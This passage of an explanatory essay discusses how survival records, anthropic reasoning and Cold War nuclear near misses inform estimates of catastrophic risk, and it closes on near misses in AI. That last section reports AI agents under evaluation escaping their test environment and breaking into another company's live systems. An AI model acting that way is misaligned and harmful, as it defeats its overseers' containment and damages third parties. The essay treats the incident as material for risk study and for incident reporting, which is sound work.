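The same reasoning works for an event that is always fatal. Suppose its chance is either 1% or 50% a century, and humanity has survived ten centuries. The probability of surviving that long is 0.99¹⁰, or 90%, at the 1% rate and 0.5¹⁰, or 0.1%, at the 50% rate, so survival favours the 1% hypothesis by about 926 to 1. Survival is much less useful for choosing between low rates, since the same ten centuries favour 0.1% over 1% by only 1.09 to 1.

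Thomas accepts that people picked because they survived are poor evidence. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet, their lack of fatal heart attacks hardly supports the diet. The skipper's report was worthless to the buyer for the same reason. For the skipper himself, though, the ten safe voyages are evidence that the hull is sound, because he boarded one particular boat without knowing its condition.

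Christopher King, in *Anthropically blind*, reaches the same conclusion by asking what a person would plan in advance. In his example, a coin is equally likely to be harmless or to have a 50% chance of killing you on each flip. Before the first flip, you must decide what forecasts you will make later, and a friend will receive a reward based on the forecasts' accuracy even if you die. After seven safe flips, the best forecast of death on the next one is 1 in 258, the ordinary Bayesian answer. If you learned nothing from surviving, it would still be 1 in 4. King admits that nobody can make such a plan about dangers from before their own birth, which limits how far the argument applies to humanity's past, but he thinks it would be a strange coincidence if the rules had changed when he was born.

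### Which observers to count

The weakest step in Thomas's argument is the move from the dog example to the Mars example. An extinction changes how many people exist, while a barking dog does not, and philosophers disagree about what people should infer from their own place among all observers.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers. This leads to the Doomsday argument that humanity will probably end fairly soon, because otherwise you would be unusually early among all humans. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is evidence for a world with many observers. That blocks the Doomsday argument, but it also means you could be almost sure that the universe contains a great many observers without any astronomical evidence.

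A small calculation shows when the choice matters. Suppose humanity passes through a single danger that is equally likely to be mild, with a 10% chance of extinction, or severe, with a 90% chance. If humanity survives, as many people will live after the danger as lived before it. If you live after it, ordinary updating favours the mild danger by 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1.

If there is only one inhabited world, self-sampling and self-indication give the same answer. Under self-sampling, a random person has a 0.9 × ½ chance of living after the danger if it is mild and a 0.1 × ½ chance if it is severe, so the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of mild. Under self-indication, you start by favouring the mild danger by 1.9 to 1.1, because it leaves more people on average. Learning that you live afterwards is then weaker evidence, and the odds again come to 9 to 1.

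Now suppose there are 100 such worlds, of which 90 survive a mild danger and 10 a severe one.

| Worlds | Assumption | Group you might have belonged to | Odds for the mild danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Self-sampling | Everyone | 9 to 1 |
| 1 | Self-indication | Everyone | 9 to 1 |
| 100 | Self-indication | Everyone | 9 to 1 |
| 100 | Self-sampling | Everyone | 5.2 to 1 |
| 100 | Self-sampling | Only people living after the danger | 1 to 1 |

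The bottom row is the only case in which humanity's survival provides no evidence about the level of risk. It requires many worlds, the self-sampling assumption, and a reference class that excludes everyone who lived before the danger.

Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, defends a group at least as narrow. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had relied on the possibility that observers could have arisen early. Turchin replies that only people able to think about the anthropic shadow should count, and that such people have existed for about 50 years. The drawback is that the answer depends on the group chosen, and we can't work out which group is right from facts about volcanoes or asteroids.

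Turchin accepts that self-indication rules out extreme versions of the shadow, such as vacuum decay every 10,000 years, but argues that weaker versions remain possible. Perhaps every habitable planet faces some danger from asteroids, since impacts may have helped to make the Earth habitable. Safe planets may also be rare. If there are 10,000 dangerous planets with a 1% survival rate and 10 safe ones, 100 dangerous planets and 10 safe ones will end up inhabited, and we probably live on a dangerous one. This is right, but survival is still informative. It lowers the odds that our planet is dangerous from 1,000:1 to 10:1, a factor of 100, as Thomas would expect. The remaining pessimism comes from the assumption that safe planets are rare.

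Even on Turchin's account, correcting for the bias would probably shorten the estimate of the Earth's habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100, which leaves millions of years. Turchin worries more that a small human action might trigger an overdue catastrophe, and gives runaway global warming as the main example.

Thomas would rather not choose between the two assumptions. People who know the chance of an event normally match their confidence to it, and Thomas thinks they should do so whether or not the event affects how many people will exist. Otherwise, nobody could interpret a coin flip without working out its effect on the future population. On this view, even the test by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues was unnecessary. They took it as given that humans had lasted long enough to become observers, and so set aside some of their best evidence that extinction is rare. If that evidence is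 included, their original bounds hold even if humans need exactly 200,000 years to develop science. The method based on the Earth's late formation discards evidence in the same way. Thomas calculates that using the plain survival record would have raised its lower limit on τ from 2.5 to 4.5 billion years.

The underlying theory is still in dispute. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, propose multiplying the probability that a particular observer exists by the probability of picking that observer from a chosen group. Their method keeps a mild form of the Doomsday argument, which Thomas's approach avoids. They say that someone who lives through a worldwide calamity has some evidence that a large share of humanity did too. They also argue that the choice of group makes no real difference as long as the group is large enough for the question. A group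 that excludes everyone from before a danger, for example, would be too small for asking how many people survive it.

Thomas makes the stronger argument about the formula, and the remaining doubts depend on unusual choices about whom to count. Those choices make little practical difference to estimates of natural extinction risk, because the fossils of other species also point to a low rate.

### Dangers our ancestors never faced

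None of these studies gives a rate for AI catastrophe. Ćirković and colleagues focus mainly on natural hazards and note that deep history generally provides little information about human-made ones. Tegmark and Bostrom exclude disasters that become possible only with new technology, such as nuclear war or engineered microbes. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues limit their bounds to risks that have stayed constant or declined, and name artificial general intelligence among the technologies that might create new risks.

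The bounds still have some use where people have made an old danger worse. If someone claims that natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone each year, then modern conditions such as air travel must have multiplied the risk at least 14 times, and a critic can ask whether that is plausible. AI risk has no such historical baseline, because people 100,000 years ago faced no version of it. The 200,000 years in e^(−200,000μ) must be replaced by the few years in which powerful AI systems have existed, and those systems have changed so much that μ may not have been constant even over that period.

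## Cold War near misses

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but this is limited evidence that the risk is low. If the risk of nuclear war were 1% a year, we would still have about a 45% chance of getting through 80 years without one. Researchers therefore also study near misses, incidents that could have led to a catastrophe but did not, to find out how close we came.

The Stanford engineer Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, illustrates the idea with Concorde. Until July 2000 the supersonic airliner had never had a fatal crash, so by fatal crash rate it was the safest plane in the world. It had made so few flights that one crash made it the most dangerous. In that crash, a tyre burst on debris, pieces of it ruptured a fuel tank, and the fuel caught fire, bringing the plane down. Concorde's tyres had already been failing at least ten times as often as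 those of ordinary airliners, and more than 10% of the failures had pierced a tank. These failures were evidence of danger that did not appear in a count of fatal crashes.

Hellman compares each year since 1955, when both superpowers had thousands of warheads, to the toss of a coin that lands on heads if there is a nuclear war. By the time he wrote, it had landed on tails 66 times in a row. The coin is probably weighted toward tails if it fell flat every time, but we should be less confident of that if it sometimes teetered on its edge first, as in a near miss.

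### Cuba and the Petrov alarm

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy and most of his advisers at first favoured air strikes followed by an invasion. They did not know that Soviet forces on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons to repel an invasion. This came out only in 1992. Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead, and on 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles.

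The day before, an American U-2 spy plane had lost its way over the Arctic and strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters took off to protect it. Because of the crisis, the American fighters carried nuclear air-to-air missiles in place of their usual ones. The Soviet and American fighters never met. About an hour after the first plane got lost, a Soviet missile shot down another U-2 over Cuba and killed the pilot. Kennedy and his advisers had agreed four days earlier to attack the launch site if this happened, but Kennedy did not order the attack.

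That same day, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. Their crews did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had been out of contact with Moscow for two days, and its captain thought war might have started. By one account, he ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, stopped him from using it. The submarine's communications officer later said that Arkhipov calmed the captain down, but that the crew never came close to firing the torpedo on purpose. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, give both versions and add that sources disagree on whether the crew could have fired it without permission from Moscow.

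The Americans who managed the Cuban missile crisis disagreed just as much about the danger. Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and one in two. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at one in 100.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system signalled that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the warning bunker, had no hard evidence that the signal was wrong, but he judged it to be a false alarm because the system was only months old and an attack with just five missiles made no sense to him. The satellites had in fact picked up reflected sunlight. This account comes from Lundgren's *What Are the Odds?* (2013), in which Petrov broke procedure by telling his superiors that the alarm was false. Baum and colleagues mention a single missile and write that Petrov did not report the alarm to his superiors. In either version,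 we don't know what the Soviet leaders would have done if he had reported an attack.

### Sixty incidents

Baum and colleagues compiled 60 incidents between 1945 and 2018, perhaps the largest such collection at the time. They used a loose test, including any incident that "might have threatened to turn into nuclear war". One entry, the Second World War, was an actual nuclear war. They sorted the incidents into 14 routes to war, ranging from deliberate escalation to faulty computer chips.

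The researchers did not try to find every incident, and they expect that American ones are overrepresented because the United States is relatively open about its past. They also did not rate how close each incident came to war, because experts disagree. Chatham House, a British think tank, argued in a 2014 study that many incidents came quite close. Bruno Tertrais argued in 2017 that none had since the Second World War. Without such ratings, the number 60 can't be turned into a probability.

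### Estimates of the yearly risk

Hellman published an early estimate in 2008. He split the path to war into steps, as in the Concorde example, and multiplied:

yearly rate of war = λ × P₁ × P₂ × P₃

Here λ is the yearly rate of events that could start a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis, and P₁ is the chance that such an event becomes a crisis. P₂ is the chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and P₃ is the chance that this grows into full-scale war. Hellman counted three possible starting events in 50 years, one of which became a crisis, so λ is 0.06 and P₁ is about 0.33. No historical figures exist for P₂ and P₃. Baum and colleagues report that Hellman tried values from 0.1 to 0.5 for each, which gives a risk of between 0.02% and 0.5% a year, a 25-fold range that comes entirely from these two guesses.

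Hellman now prefers a cruder method that gives a higher estimate. He rejects 10% a year as too high, since the chance of 66 years without a war would then be about 1 in 1,000. He rejects 0.1% as too low, because we would then expect about 1,000 years, and some 15 crises as bad as Cuba, before a nuclear war. This leaves roughly 1%, meaning anywhere from 0.3% to 3%. His lower limit depends on how dangerous Cuba was. If such a crisis happens once in 66 years, Kennedy's odds imply a yearly risk of 0.5% to 0.8%, while Bundy's imply 0.015%.

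In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), Barrett, Baum and Hostetler modelled false alarms like Petrov's. In the American system, officers hold a "missile display conference" after a signal from one kind of sensor. If a different kind of sensor confirms it, they hold a "threat assessment conference", and if the threat still looks real, a "missile attack conference" with the president. The data they used cover 1977 to 1983, when 999 false alarms reached the display stage, six reached the assessment stage and none reached the president.

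Barrett and colleagues estimated the probability of steps that had never happened by starting, as Laplace's rule does, from the assumption that every probability is equally likely. Their average estimate for a war between the United States and Russia by this route is 2% a year, with a median of 0.9% and a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis, the average falls to 1% and the median to 0.3%. Because of the starting assumption, halving the number of false alarms in the model does not halve the risk. With fewer harmless alarms on record, each one has a higher estimated chance of reaching the president.

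Lundgren estimated the chance of nuclear war over the 66 years from 1945 at 13% from crises, 44% from accidents and false alarms, and 19% from a conventional world war that turned nuclear, for a combined 61%. The combined figure is the chance of war if history could be rerun at the risk levels he estimated. It allows for worse luck than we had, such as another Cuban crisis in the early 1980s.

That figure depends heavily on Petrov. Lundgren weighted each mishap by how easily someone might have mistaken it for an attack, and the weights add up to 100. He started with a 10% chance of a mistake per unit and gave that estimate the weight of five units of evidence. Counting the Petrov alarm as the one actual mistake brought the chance to (0.5 + 1)/(5 + 100), or 1.4%. Without the incident, it would be 0.5%, and the risk from the mishaps of the Cold War would fall from 35% to 15%. But Petrov did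 not mistake the signal for an attack. Lundgren counts the case because the Soviet system was prone to error and Petrov departed from its procedures. That is defensible, but a reader who counts it as a success for human judgment will get a much lower number. When Lundgren halved or doubled all ten of his main assumptions, the 61% changed to between 16% and 95%.

| Estimate | What it covers | Risk per year |
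|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2008 | A crisis like Cuba that ends in full-scale war | 0.02–0.5% |
| Hellman, later | Any full-scale nuclear war | 0.3–3% |
| Barrett and colleagues | US–Russian war through a false alarm | 0.02–7% |
| Lundgren | Three routes, Cold War only | 2.1% |

Simon Beard, who studies human extinction at Cambridge, compared estimates like these and concluded that the risk is probably around 0.1% a year and could be much higher. The variety of methods gives him some confidence, but the methods overlap considerably. Barrett and colleagues took their rate of crises from Hellman, and every model uses guesses for the last steps before war.

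Forecasters have also made predictions about particular conflicts. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) collects several from the autumn of 2022, when people feared that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of this happening within a year at 16%, and the chance of nuclear war spreading beyond Ukraine at 1.6%. Max Tegmark put the chance of an imminent global nuclear war at 17%. None of these events happened, which is mild evidence against the 17% estimate and almost no evidence against the 1.6% estimate.

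### Ten escapes in a row

Hellman thinks 25% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that B-59 would have used its torpedo, since one of the two officers involved wanted to. But if there were ten incidents, each with a 25% chance of causing a nuclear war, the chance of getting through all of them would be 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%, so either we were very lucky or 25% is too high.

Repeated escapes from nuclear war are evidence against high estimates of the risk per incident. Suppose an analyst can't decide whether such incidents typically carry a 25% or a 2.5% risk of war. The chance of escaping all of ten incidents is 5.6% in the first case and 78% in the second, so ten escapes favour the lower figure by about 14 to 1. A single escape would favour it by only 1.3 to 1, so an expert who examines one incident at a time can find each high estimate reasonable even though the estimates are implausible together.

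A list of near misses cannot by itself show how often such incidents end in war, because it would contain only escapes even if most similar incidents had ended in war. For nuclear incidents, we can also count the failures, since a nuclear war would be hard to overlook. There has been no nuclear war since 1945.

Years without nuclear war should lower someone's estimate of the risk less if they held that estimate firmly. Dynomight (2024), in *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, imagines a person in late 1962 who thinks that the Cuban Missile Crisis had a 25% chance of ending in nuclear war and that such a crisis has a 4% chance of happening each year, which makes the risk 1% a year. After 62 years without a nuclear war, the estimate falls to 0.637% if the person began with a broad prior, under which the true risk could easily have been much lower or higher than 1%, but only to 0.986%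 if the prior was concentrated close to 1%.

Suppose you pull the trigger of a revolver and hear a click. If you knew that the gun was either fully loaded or empty, you now know that it is empty. But if you knew that exactly half the chambers were loaded, and you spin the cylinder again, the next pull is as dangerous as the last. Dynomight points out that the same reasoning applies if you fire into the ground, so it doesn't depend on the possibility of dying.

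The broad prior is roughly what someone would have after watching 110 years of nuclear deterrence and seeing about one war. The narrow prior would require about 4,400 years and 44 wars. Nobody has nearly that much experience, so the broad prior is far more reasonable. Even with the broad prior, the peaceful years reduce the estimate by only about a third.

### What the lists leave out

Baum and colleagues suggest that the anthropic shadow makes the risk of nuclear war look lower than it is. Thomas disputes this argument, but even if it holds, the effect is limited because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Lundgren considers a war that kills 80% of humanity through nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks sunlight and harvests fail. If there were equal numbers of worlds with and without such a war, one person in six would live after a war, instead of one in two. Observers would find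 peace more often than the true risk implies, but many would still live in a world that had been through a war.

Secrecy is a bigger problem. The story of B-59's torpedo took 40 years to come out. Lundgren started from a list of 20 mishaps, almost all American, and doubled it, assuming the Soviet side had about as many. This barely raises the estimated risk, because it also doubles the number of mishaps that ended without a war. By Laplace's rule, 20 harmless mishaps in 66 years imply a yearly risk of 1.38%, and 40 imply 1.44%. Hidden incidents change the estimate much more if they came unusually close to war, as the B-59 incident may have.

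The lists also contain incidents that probably never came close to nuclear war. One of the 60 entries is the Islamic State's attempt in 2014 to obtain "red mercury", a nuclear material that does not exist. Another is the Azerbaijan crisis of 1946. President Truman later claimed to have threatened Stalin with nuclear weapons during the crisis, but historians have found no sign that he did. An analyst who gives every entry the same chance of causing a war would give these incidents as much weight as the Cuban missile crisis.

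People who agree on the facts of a near miss can still draw opposite conclusions from it. In 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and five of the six safety devices on one of its nuclear bombs failed. An optimist can say that the sixth worked, and a pessimist that only one was left. It helps to ask what prevented the disaster. In 1979 a training tape made American computers show a massive Soviet attack, but a planned check of radar and satellites showed nothing, and officers called off the alert after six minutes. Petrov's 1983 decision to report a missile warning as a false alarm was a hunch that went against procedure, and another officer might not have had it.

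Organisations have an incentive to take the optimist's view. After the 1979 alarm, a State Department official wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them was disturbing.

### Near misses in AI

The OECD found that laws and databases differ on whether near misses count as AI incidents, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026). *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that the OECD's own definition requires actual harm, but also considers events that could have caused harm a valuable source of learning.

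Whether an incident counts as a near miss also depends on which disaster one has in mind. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) draw on OpenAI's report on the incident at Hugging Face to recount how, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into another company's live systems. This was an actual security breach rather than a near miss, but as a step towards an AI catastrophe it resembles one of Concorde's burst tyres. Many catastrophe scenarios require agents to escape containment, but the agents would also need the ability and inclination to cause mass harm, and to avoid being stopped. A useful record of an incident would include which of these steps were completed and what ended it.

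Most public records don't contain enough information for this. Srivastava and Sah (2026) point out in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* that collections such as the AI Incident Database mainly capture events that attract attention. To turn incidents into rates, researchers would also need to know how many systems were in use, just as Wald's calculation needed the number of planes that set out. Most databases also don't record how freely the system could act without human approval.

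In an invented example from Srivastava and Sah, a bank's AI handles 1,000 loan applications a month and gets 30 of them wrong. If the system runs almost unsupervised, 25.5 of these errors cause harm on average. If people review its decisions, only 4.5 do. The AI makes 30 errors either way, but someone who sees only the harm might conclude that it makes far fewer when people review its decisions. The other errors are near misses, which the bank would have to log itself.

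Several papers from 2026 recommend that companies do this. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls for simple reporting channels and protection for people who raise concerns. Barkett and colleagues recommend anonymous reporting like that in American aviation, where staff can describe mistakes without fear of punishment. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses countries partly on whether their reporting systems explicitly cover near misses. Such reports would need careful interpretation, because a company that encourages staff to report near misses may record more of them even as its systems get safer.

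Barkett and colleagues also worry about how AI companies interpret their successes. They draw on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed. Engineers had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights, but every shuttle came back, and managers gradually accepted the damage as normal. By the night before the launch, engineers who wanted a delay had to prove the flight was unsafe. Barkett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI, where each model a company releases without a disaster makes it harder to argue for stricter standards on the next. They want companies to produce new evidence of safety for each generation of models.

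The absence of disaster is weak evidence of safety, so it goes too far to call the inference logically invalid. This applies to the years without nuclear war and to the shuttle's 24 safe flights before the Challenger disaster. Even with a 4% chance of disaster on each flight, there was a 38% chance that all 24 would be safe. The shuttle managers' worse mistake was to count flights with damaged seals as plain successes, when the damage showed that those flights could have ended in disaster. For AI, past releases without a catastrophe are even weaker evidence of safety, because a new model may be able to do things that its predecessors could not.

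The paper has a selection problem of its own. Its three main cases, *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, all ended badly, and they include no organisations that cut similar corners without an accident. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases can't show how often such drift ends in failure, and that what they see at AI companies could be ordinary learning. They propose telling the two apart by comparing successive versions of the companies' safety policies, since learning should change the rules when new safety evidence appears, while drift should loosen them when a competitor pulls ahead.
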